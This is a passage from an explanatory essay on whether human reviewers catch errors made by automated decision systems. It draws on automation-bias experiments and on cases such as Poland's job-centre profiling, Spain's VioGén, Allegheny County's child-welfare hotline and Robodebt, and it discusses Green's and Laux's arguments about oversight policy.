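These totals treat all errors as equally harmful. If some do more harm than others, each side of the rule has to include the harm per error. Suppose half of the agency's errors are wrongful refusals, and caseworkers review only the 30,000 refusals. They catch 500 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals but overturn 2% of the 29,000 correct ones, which creates 580 wrongful grants and raises the total number of errors by 80. But if the agency considers a wrongful refusal three times as harmful as a wrongful grant, and counts each wrongful grant as one unit of harm, the review prevents 1,500 units and causes 580. The review is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal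 is more than 1.16 times as harmful as a wrongful grant.

With the same catch and override rates, caseworkers reviewing the 70,000 grants would stop 500 wrongful grants but create 1,380 wrongful refusals. This supports the practice, in ETIAS and Norway's immigration directorate, of having people review only possible refusals.

### Following wrong advice

Long before current AI systems, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves operators to watch for rare faults and then take over a process they no longer practise, a job people do badly. Gaube and colleagues describe the same dilemma with AI, where people who rely on a system may lose the expertise they need to oversee it.

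In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People without the aid were better at monitoring. Those with it made errors of omission, missing events the aid didn't flag, and errors of commission, following its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. At the welfare agency, a caseworker who approves the refusal despite the back wages on the payslip makes an error of commission, while overlooking a forged payslip because the software raised no alert is an error of omission.

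Expertise gives only partial protection against a system's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

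| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, also found that more training protected against automation bias. The effect was very large, but the sample was tiny and the residents read written case descriptions instead of images.

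Teachers performed poorly on a much easier task. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10. The teachers also had a list of which of the five answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark. Some saw an exercise that deserved 8 and others saw one that deserved 2, so the given mark was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had given the mark, then asked what mark the exercise deserved.

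When the mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI system had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Teachers who believed the AI was competent were more likely to let its harsh marks stand, but the researchers measured these beliefs after the grading, so this result only suggests a cause.

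Refusing benefits resembles giving a harsh mark, so caseworkers might defer to software in the cases where deference hurts claimants most. But the label had only a modest effect. Even when the mark carried a colleague's name, nearly half of the original three-point error remained. Most of the failure to correct harsh marks therefore came from deferring to any existing mark, and would have occurred without AI.

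Doctors who use large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, have similar difficulties. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025, in which physicians trained in AI received either erroneous or error-free recommendations. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a summary of studies, concludes that physicians remain vulnerable to automation bias when the model makes mistakes.

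In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40.0% when it did not. This difference alone doesn't prove that the software misled them, since the cases it got wrong may also have been harder for people. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a more informative experiment with 223 health professionals, which also measured accuracy without advice. Wrong advice reduced accuracy below that baseline.

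Seeing the consequences of a wrong output doesn't always help people learn to reject it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a medicine. The physicians saw the result of each treatment. These results showed that all the patients were equally sensitive, but the physicians struggled to learn this. Caseworkers at the welfare agency get much weaker feedback, because they usually don't find out what happened to a claimant they refused.

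### Rejecting right advice

People also reject correct outputs. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict defendants' behaviour with the help of risk assessment software. The workers made worse predictions than the software alone, even though they could see its advice, and they were poor judges of both their own accuracy and the software's. Seeing the software's scores also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants.

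The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. This is a serious problem for human review, since organisations mostly automate tasks they believe software does well. But the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and an average across very different tasks can't predict what will happen at a particular agency.

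In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that giving radiologists an AI system's predictions did not improve their performance on average, although giving them more information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both rest partly on the same information. In an earlier version of the study, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists stop making these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case entirely to a person or entirely to the AI.

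The same pattern appeared with an early language model. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning in one randomised study, though the model did well on its own. A later trial on patient care found a modest improvement.

Some experiments find that people trust systems too much and others that they trust them too little, partly because an experiment's design limits which mistake it can find. Every mark in the Greek experiment was wrong, so teachers could not wrongly reject a correct one. If the software in an experiment is nearly always right, most disagreements with it will be mistakes by people.

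The two mistakes can also occur together. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people gave too little weight to the AI's predictions, mostly because they overestimated their own accuracy. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. A caseworker could likewise accept refusals with little scrutiny when the software's confidence appears high, which lowers the catch rate, and then overrule it too often on the files they study closely, which raises the wrongful override rate.

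### Advice that fits a prejudice

A reviewer's willingness to follow a system can depend on whom the output is about. Selective adherence means following advice when it fits one's existing beliefs or prejudices and rejecting it when it doesn't. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this in the second and third of three Dutch experiments they published in 2023. In the second, 904 participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. It was conducted soon after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggest that the civil servants had become more alert to discrimination.

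A 2023 study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found that Dutch police officers trusted recommendations that confirmed their professional judgment. Such officers would provide little protection against errors they would have made themselves.

The largest experiment on whether professionals correct discriminatory software comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants", who did sums and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. They earned more if the person they picked had done more sums or repaid more.

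One group of professionals decided without AI. A second group had advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. A third had advice from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, but the group followed its advice as readily as the second group followed the fair system's.

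Without AI, the professionals favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system, while the generic system led to discrimination against women and Italians. The fair system did not remove nationality bias, which matched the professionals' own preferences, since Germans preferred Germans and Italians preferred Italians. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

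That conclusion is sound, but the experiment doesn't show that software makes people act more on their prejudices. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either system as without one. Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher, they picked that person only about 55% of the time. The payment may also have mattered, because most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, including the discriminatory one. The experiment therefore rewarded them for accuracy and not for fairness. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair. An employer that wants reviewers to stop discrimination would have to tell them so and reward them for it.

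American participants followed biased AI suggestions in a hiring experiment at the University of Washington. They chose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that taking a test of unconscious associations at the start reduced the bias by 13%.

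### Attempts to improve review

The best-supported change is to have reviewers decide before they see the system's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes this as a "cognitive forcing function", a step that makes people think for themselves, and reports that such steps reduce over-reliance. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, participants least liked the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Reviewers who have already committed to an answer might also overturn more correct outputs, because people tend to be overconfident in their own judgment. Before adopting this method, an agency should measure how often reviewers accept wrong outputs and how often they overturn correct ones.

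Explanations do not reliably help people catch a system's mistakes, though in principle a caseworker who sees why the software recommended refusal can spot a bad reason. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2024 study of personnel selection by Cecil and others, in which explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect advice. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the whole task. By that standard, a chart of monthly income with the unusual month marked would help the woman with the back wages more than a list of factors and weights.

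Warnings have a small effect. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93% of people warned about errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those not warned. But noticing that a system makes errors is easier than correcting the right outputs, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment followed the discriminatory system despite a warning. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the Greek experiment, said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that "it's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong". Her team is developing a programme to show teachers how and when their judgment is likely to fail.

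Practice with a system's failures works better than being told about them, at least in part. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with a computer aid. Those who saw the aid sometimes fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but this did not reliably stop them from following wrong advice. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following wrong advice) but not errors of omission (missing problems the system didn't flag). That makes sense, because people can check advice they are given but have no prompt to look for a problem the system missed.

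The same experiment from 2000 tested whether a second person helps. Two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events and to follow wrong instructions. Crew members shared a screen and talked to each other, so their errors were not independent. The result casts doubt on having two caseworkers review a file together, but not on the AI Act's rule that two people must separately verify a biometric match. An agency that adds a second reviewer should hide the first reviewer's decision from the second.

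Giving people more time to investigate may not be enough. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) reports two experiments in which people evaluated answers from an AI model they knew was usually, but not always, correct. The review procedures the researchers tested had no overall advantage. In the main experiment, participants who researched an answer online became more confident in it even when it was wrong. A caseworker with half an hour for each file could similarly spend it finding support for the software's recommendation.

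A simpler improvement is to make corrections easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The finding about effort supports the earlier proposal that an override should take no longer than an approval. This would stop some reviewers from leaving errors they had already seen, though it would not help them recognise errors.

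An agency could also direct people to the cases where they are likely to do better than the software. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, experts checking an AI system's grading preferred to concentrate on borderline cases and the system's known weaknesses rather than check every answer. At the welfare agency, this would mean giving claims with irregular income to caseworkers and letting the software decide simple ones. The results from radiology also support this approach, but somebody must first find out where the software is weak.

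### From the laboratory to the office

Randomised experiments are good at showing what causes a mistake. When teachers see identical work and only the label differs, the label must explain any difference in their judgements beyond chance. But experiments are a poor guide to how many errors reviewers catch in everyday work, because the catch rate depends on the task, the system and the people, and all three differ between laboratories and offices.

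Errors are usually far more common in experiments than in real use. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the mammograms used to test the radiologists and in all of the Greek exercises, compared with 2% of outputs at the imaginary agency. A caseworker who sees an error in one of every 50 files has fewer chances to become suspicious than someone who sees one in every third case, and might miss a larger share. But caseworkers can learn over several years how a system tends to behave, ask a colleague or phone an employer, and the Greek teachers could do none of these things.

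The participants may also be unrepresentative. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on easy identification tasks where the AI's advice was wrong. The odds of following the wrong advice were about 61% lower for the West Point group, after the researchers accounted for performance in practice rounds, attitudes to AI and other differences. Experiments with online volunteers may therefore exaggerate how often trained staff would make this mistake. But the results for radiologists and physicians show that training doesn't eliminate the problem.

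The effects of some working conditions remain poorly understood. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes conflicting results on whether time pressure causes automation bias, and suggests that the effect depends on the task. It is therefore unclear how time pressure affects caseworkers who have three minutes per file. Most experiments also last an hour or two, so they can't show what happens after a year of approving refusals under a monthly target.

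Most research on how people and AI complement each other uses narrow prediction or classification tasks, as *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* points out, while actual oversight can mean reading long documents, checking facts and noticing deception. A caseworker comparing a claimant's letter, payslips and tenancy agreement is doing something closer to this kind of oversight, so results from studies where people give a mammogram a single rating may not apply.

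### Testing reviewers at work

Figures from experiments don't transfer reliably, so an organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers are effective has to test them on its own cases. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to assess human oversight. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but an organisation could tick every item and still have reviewers who catch nothing. An auditor can also observe whether overseers detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. This produces direct evidence but costs more and requires people who know how to run such studies.

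*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested directly whether people catch an AI agent's mistakes. Participants completed six programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained an obvious planted defect, sometimes a hidden one, and sometimes none. The researchers separately measured how thorough and confident participants felt, what they did to check the work, and whether they found and fixed the defect. A welfare agency that only surveyed its caseworkers would learn how they felt, and one that only examined system logs would learn what they did to check. Neither agency would learn whether its caseworkers caught the errors, because a caseworker could feel confident, open the payslip and still approve the wrongful refusal.

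A test must include correct outputs as well as planted errors, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. It also has to be fairly large. If a caseworker catches 25 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 64%. To be reasonably sure that the same caseworker overturns fewer than 1% of correct outputs, the agency would need to see them review about 300 correct files without wrongly overriding any. At three minutes a file, the 350 files would take 17.5 hours. Testing all 100 caseworkers would take 1,750 hours, and the agency might have to repeat the tests after each major software update.

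The agency could spread the 350 files needed to test one caseworker across all its caseworkers, at three or four each. This pooled test would show whether review as a whole reduces errors, which matters most to claimants, but it would not identify a caseworker who approves everything. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by running a test when a checklist gives no clear result. For decisions as serious as refusing income support, a checklist that finds no problems is weak evidence, so at least a pooled test seems worthwhile.

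Some of an overseer's duties are harder to test because nobody can say for certain which outputs are wrong. The agency can plant a misread payslip because the rules determine the woman's income, but fairness has several definitions, and a system can't satisfy all of them at once. Before the agency could plant unfair refusals and report how often its caseworkers catch them, it would have to choose a definition and publish it.

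## What happens to human review in systems already in use?

In systems already in use, reviewers vary widely in how often they change outputs. Polish job centre clerks changed about one in 100, and Spanish police about one in 20. Child welfare staff in one American county rejected a third of their software's strongest recommendations, and were more likely to reject those that a fault had made wrong. Unlike most experiments, these cases involve real staff with queues and supervisors, but the results are harder to interpret because researchers seldom know which outputs were wrong.

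### Poland's job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. The software scored 24 pieces of information from registration records and from an interview in which clerks had to fit people's answers into set lists. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, about two-thirds of people went into the middle group, which received most of the resources. Around 30% went into a group for people with serious difficulties, such as addiction or chronic illness, and job centres offered them little in practice.

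The software was supposed to advise, and clerks could choose a different group. They did so in just under 1% of cases according to early statistics, while other counts put the share higher but still below 4%. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. They had to justify a decision only if it differed from the software's.

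Despite these figures, 44% of job centres in a government evaluation called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that clerks criticised the algorithm but were reluctant to override it, and sometimes worked around it without openly correcting it. A clerk could, for instance, change an interview answer so that the software put the person in the group the clerk wanted, and the records would then show that the clerk agreed with the software.

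Practice also differed between offices. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from a Berlin internet research institute, reports that many clerks let the computer decide, others treated its result as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to match what the unemployed person expected. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 study of the same system, links oversight to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, as well as to the cognitive limits that most earlier research had examined. Training about automation bias would do little for a clerk who noticed a mistake but was afraid of a supervisor.

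The system ended only after institutions outside the job centres intervened. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that it was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the group that received little help. The Human Rights Commissioner referred the case to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have decided which data the software used. The government then decided to scrap the system by December 2019. Better clerks could not have fixed everything, because the labour ministry had tuned the scoring in advance to put about 60% of people in the middle group, and a clerk handling a single file could not have seen or changed that.

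### Police risk scores in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports domestic violence, police enter her answers to a series of questions into VioGén, software that rates her risk of further abuse from "no risk" to "extreme". Her protection depends on the result. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers discreetly check on women with the lowest scores from time to time and give an alarm button to those with the highest. Officers who see a greater danger can raise the score by hand.

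Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, reports that police officers kept Viogén's automatic risk score in 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch traces this figure to a 2014 study, so it is weak evidence of what police do now. According to a passage from the audit in the AI Incident Database, officers raised the score even less often when they felt overworked. An officer's workload doesn't reduce the danger to a woman, so some women probably didn't get an increase they needed. The audit also warned that if officers lack clear instructions on when and how to intervene, a woman's score may depend on who takes her report.

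Eticas offered to examine VioGén from the inside, but the interior ministry did not approve this in 2018, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. The auditors therefore relied partly on interviews with survivors. Of the women interviewed, 80% reported problems with VioGén, but Eticas acknowledges that its sample does not represent all victims.

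In 2022 the VioGén software rated Lobna Hemid, a 32-year-old woman in Madrid, at low risk. Police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband, whom police had held overnight, killed her seven weeks later. The Star's *an algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes this case, but also reports that VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall.

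A killing after a low score doesn't by itself prove that the score was wrong. If one in 1,000 women with a low score will suffer a serious attack, a system that correctly rates 50,000 women as low risk will still be followed by 50 attacks. Judging the review would require knowing whether the officers had information, left out of the score, that pointed to greater danger. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, after officials faced questions about the system's effectiveness.

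### A software fault in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides better evidence, because a fault made some of its software's scores wrong and researchers could later identify which ones. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, software has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child will be placed outside the home or that somebody will report the family again. If the predicted risk of placement is high enough, the screen marks the investigation as mandatory, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

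For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the score's inputs. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the software should have shown and compared it with what staff saw and did. They had data on 11,802 calls from before and after the software was introduced.

Staff took the scores into account without following them blindly. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the software was introduced, but shifted their effort towards calls with high scores. They declined to investigate 34% of the cases marked as mandatory, and 43% of those marked by mistake, even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval.

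Staff were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. What the investigations found suggests that this was good judgment, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families in the same range. Staff corrected much less when scores were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

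De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for these results. Staff heard the call themselves and could look up the original records, which were correct even when the software's inputs were not. They had also made these decisions for years without a score. At the imaginary welfare agency, a caseworker who sees the payslip and used to assess claims by hand would be in a similar position. New recruits who have only worked with the software might not do as well, but the researchers leave that question open.

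The result is encouraging but limited. Staff still followed most of the mistaken "mandatory" marks. A score counts as wrong here if it differs from what the software would have shown with the right data, and many of these errors were small. Correctly calculated scores can also mislead, and the fault gives no evidence of whether staff notice when they do. The study examined past decisions, so it can't establish which feature of the hotline explains the result.

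### Robodebt and Amazon's warehouses

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, largely removed human review. Before it, officials investigated differences between the income that benefit claimants reported and the income in their tax records, and could ask employers for details before claiming a debt. Under Robodebt, software found the differences and claimants had to explain them. If they couldn't produce payslips, the software spread their annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months and nothing for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Benefits properly received while out of work would look like overpayments.

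Robodebt claimed unlawful debts from hundreds of thousands of people. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, and in September 2025 the Australian government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The scheme has no meaningful override rate because it had left claimants to catch the errors. Reinstating reviewers would have helped only if they could reject income averaging, since officials instructed to use it would have approved the same false debts case by case.

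Amazon kept humans involved in dismissing warehouse workers, at least formally. In a 2018 letter quoted by SmarterArticles, the company's lawyer wrote that its system tracked workers' productivity and automatically generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that a machine dismissed anyone and said supervisors could override the process. About 300 full-time workers at its Baltimore warehouse, which had some 2,500 full-time staff, lost their jobs for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018.

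Those 300 dismissals include only the cases that supervisors did not stop. Supervisors would have overridden half of the system's proposed dismissals if they cancelled another 300, but only about 1% if they cancelled three. Amazon's defence would be true either way, because it concerned what supervisors were able to do. Uber also pointed to human reviews when it defended its account suspensions.

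### What a low override rate can mean

An override rate does put a ceiling on how many errors reviewers corrected, provided somebody knows how often the system is wrong:

share of errors corrected ≤ override rate ÷ system error rate

If the Polish software put 10% of people in the wrong group, clerks who changed 1% of its results corrected at most a tenth of the mistakes. If it was wrong about only 1% of people, the same clerks might have corrected every mistake. Nobody has published an error rate for the system, and it would be hard to calculate one because the law referred only vaguely to a person's needs.

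A low rate therefore has several possible explanations, and each would leave different traces.

| Why reviewers change so little | What would support this explanation |
|---|---|
| The system is nearly always right | Independent assessors recheck a random sample without seeing the outputs and find few errors |
| Reviewers defer to the system | The sample contains many errors, and reviewers also approve test files with planted ones |
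| Reviewers fear the consequences | They identify the errors in a confidential test but leave them alone at work, and those who override get worse appraisals |
| Reviewers have no time | Overrides fall when the queue grows, although the mix of cases stays the same |
| Reviewers work around the system | Records show them editing answers and running the calculation again until the result changes |

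More than one explanation can apply in the same office. In Poland there is evidence for fear, lack of time and workarounds. In Spain the link with workload suggests lack of time, but an office would need to compare similar cases from busy and quiet weeks to confirm this.

The most useful comparison is Allegheny County's, which sets override rates on wrong outputs against those on correct ones. Most agencies can't wait for a software fault to make this comparison, but they can make it by rechecking a sample of files. *Humanwashing* proposes surveying people who work with AI systems about how often they override the systems or defer to them. Few organisations publish even this, so the surveys would fill a gap, but they would need to be combined with independent checks of the outputs.

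High override rates can be just as misleading, because an inspector might take them as evidence of good review. American judges often depart from the recommendations of risk assessment software, usually to detain defendants the software would have released. Several studies found that judges were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

### Green's case against oversight policies

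Ben Green included the studies of American judges in his evidence against relying on human oversight at all. Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some emphasised officials' discretion, and some required "meaningful" human input. He argued that all three approaches require people to do things they mostly can't do.

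A ban on solely automated decisions has little effect where an official already signs off on decisions, and it encourages agencies to add a token official where none does. Discretion helps only if officials know when to use it, and Green found that they usually override the system at the wrong times. In London, police officers judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Policies on meaningful human input typically require reviewers to understand the system and weigh all relevant information. But explanations can increase trust in wrong outputs, and people unknowingly give more weight to the factors a score emphasises.

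Green also argues that these policies make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the tool can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it never does. He thinks the court, given its doubts about the tool's accuracy, should have barred judges from using it until it improved.

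Having a human in the process also lets an agency promote its software while playing down the software's role in decisions. Austria's employment service described its algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm merely a "second opinion".

Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to show in writing that an algorithm suits the task and is trustworthy before using it in important decisions. If the agency relies on human oversight, it would also need evidence that people can provide it. Developers would test how people perform with the software, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use it, and the agency would keep monitoring it after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the algorithm could be used. Green bases this proposal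 on a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

Robodebt's designers would have struggled at the first step, where they would have had to defend treating average income as actual income. The Polish ministry could perhaps have defended its scoring, but a trial with clerks might have shown that they almost never used their power to change the result.

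### Replies to Green

The Allegheny study is the obvious counterexample, and Green cites it as an exception to the general pattern. Staff there recognised many errors under real conditions, despite a rule that made some overrides harder. De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that people who are free to contradict software can guard against its faults, and they warned against full automation. The study rules out the claim that officials can never oversee an algorithm, but Green's proposal doesn't depend on that claim. He would presume that oversight fails until an agency shows otherwise, which an agency like Allegheny County's might be able to do.

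The study raises a harder problem for the tests that Green wants before launch, because staff succeeded partly through experience and access to records, which a short trial might not reproduce. A trial could also make a system look better than it is, since officials who know that researchers are watching may be more careful than they would be a year later with a full queue of cases. Green's requirement for continued monitoring partly addresses this, but an agency that has already trained its staff and dismissed its old assessors will be reluctant to act on bad results.

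One of his criticisms is also out of date. None of the policies he examined defined meaningful oversight, but California's privacy rules and Colorado's law now specify what a reviewer must know and be able to do. His main criticism still applies because neither requires proof that reviewers catch errors.

Johann Laux accepts much of Green's evidence but draws a different conclusion. In a 2023 article on "institutionalised distrust", Laux assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies have long assumed the same about people in power, so they limit terms of office, require reasons for decisions, share decisions among several people and let courts review them. Laux would build similar protections around human oversight, so that it doesn't depend on any one overseer being reliable.

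At the welfare agency, this could mean rotating reviewers between teams, sending difficult refusals to a panel and having outside auditors recheck a sample. A tribunal could hear appeals, and the agency could publish the results of all these checks. Each layer would miss some errors, but a claimant would suffer only from those that every layer missed. This works only if the layers check independently, as the two people who verify a biometric match must. If reviewers, panel and tribunal all work from the same income summary, none of them will see the back wages.

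Poland's experience supports Laux up to a point. Auditors, the Human Rights Commissioner and the courts ended the system after clerks had changed almost nothing, but this took about five years, during which job centres continued sorting people into groups. Distrustful institutions are good at ending a bad system, but they are slow to help the people in it. This delay is a reason to ask for Green's evidence before launch as well, particularly where a wrong decision can deprive someone of income or put them in danger.

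### Who takes the blame?

A "moral crumple zone" is an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely control. The phrase comes from cars, whose crumple zones absorb the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 account, the operator instead protects the technology and the reputation of whoever built or bought it.

Green describes a case in Detroit in which police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly incorrect. All three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief did too, saying that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the force disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

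The people closest to the arrest certainly took the blame, but it is less clear that they had little control. They could not choose the software, but they could have looked for other evidence before arresting anyone, and Green accepts that they should have investigated more thoroughly. If 96 of every 100 matches are wrong, an officer who knows this has good reason to distrust a match, so how much blame the investigators deserve depends largely on whether anyone had told them the error rate. The chief knew it and kept the system in use. Disciplining the detective may have been fair, but disciplining only the detective was not, so Elish's idea fits the treatment of the chief and the companies better than that of the detective.

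In Robodebt, by contrast, frontline staff were hard to blame because they had made few of the decisions, and the royal commission criticised ministers and senior officials. If an official had signed each debt notice, the government could have blamed officials for carelessly signing thousands of them.

The prospect of blame also affects reviewers' decisions before anything goes wrong. Suppose a hotline worker in Allegheny County closes a case that the software marked for mandatory investigation, and the child is later hurt. The record will show that the worker overruled a warning. A colleague who closed a low-scoring case with the same result can point to the score, though both may have used equally good judgment. Reviewers who understand this have a reason to agree with the software even when they think it is wrong, as the Polish clerks did when they worried about their supervisors.

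## Can human review keep up with the number of decisions?

Human review can keep up only if an organisation employs enough reviewers or sends them a small share of the cases. Otherwise reviewers have less time for each case, until they are approving outputs without reading them. This lack of time explains a good deal of rubber-stamping without assuming that anyone is lazy or biased.

### The price of reading every file

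The number of reviewers depends on three quantities:

reviewers needed = decisions × minutes per case ÷ minutes each reviewer works

Suppose the imaginary welfare agency wants a person to spend ten minutes on each of its 100,000 monthly claims. If each reviewer has 120 hours a month to review claims, after leave, training and meetings, the agency needs about 139 reviewers. At one minute per claim, it needs about 14.

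| Time per file | Reviewers for all 100,000 claims | Reviewers for the 30,000 refusals only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 139 | 42 |
| 5 minutes | 69 | 21 |
| 1 minute | 14 | 4 |
| 1.2 seconds | Less than one | Less than one |

An agency that budgets for 14 reviewers has therefore limited them to about one minute per claim, even if its policy calls for careful consideration. Staff can end up rubber-stamping claims without anyone ordering them to. If the agency had 100 reviewers and insisted on ten minutes per claim, they would finish 72,000 claims a month and the backlog would grow by 28,000. A manager could hire 39 more people, let claimants wait, or cut the time to about seven minutes, which is the only option that avoids both hiring and a growing backlog that month.

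Better software adds to the pressure on human review because reviewers spend more time for each error they catch. Spending ten minutes on every claim takes about 16,700 hours a month. If reviewers catch half of the 2,000 errors, each correction takes nearly 17 hours of work. If the supplier cut the errors to 500 and reviewers still caught half, each correction would take about 67 hours. A finance director would reasonably ask whether the money could do more good elsewhere, although a claimant affected by one of the remaining errors would need a reviewer just as much as before.

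### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

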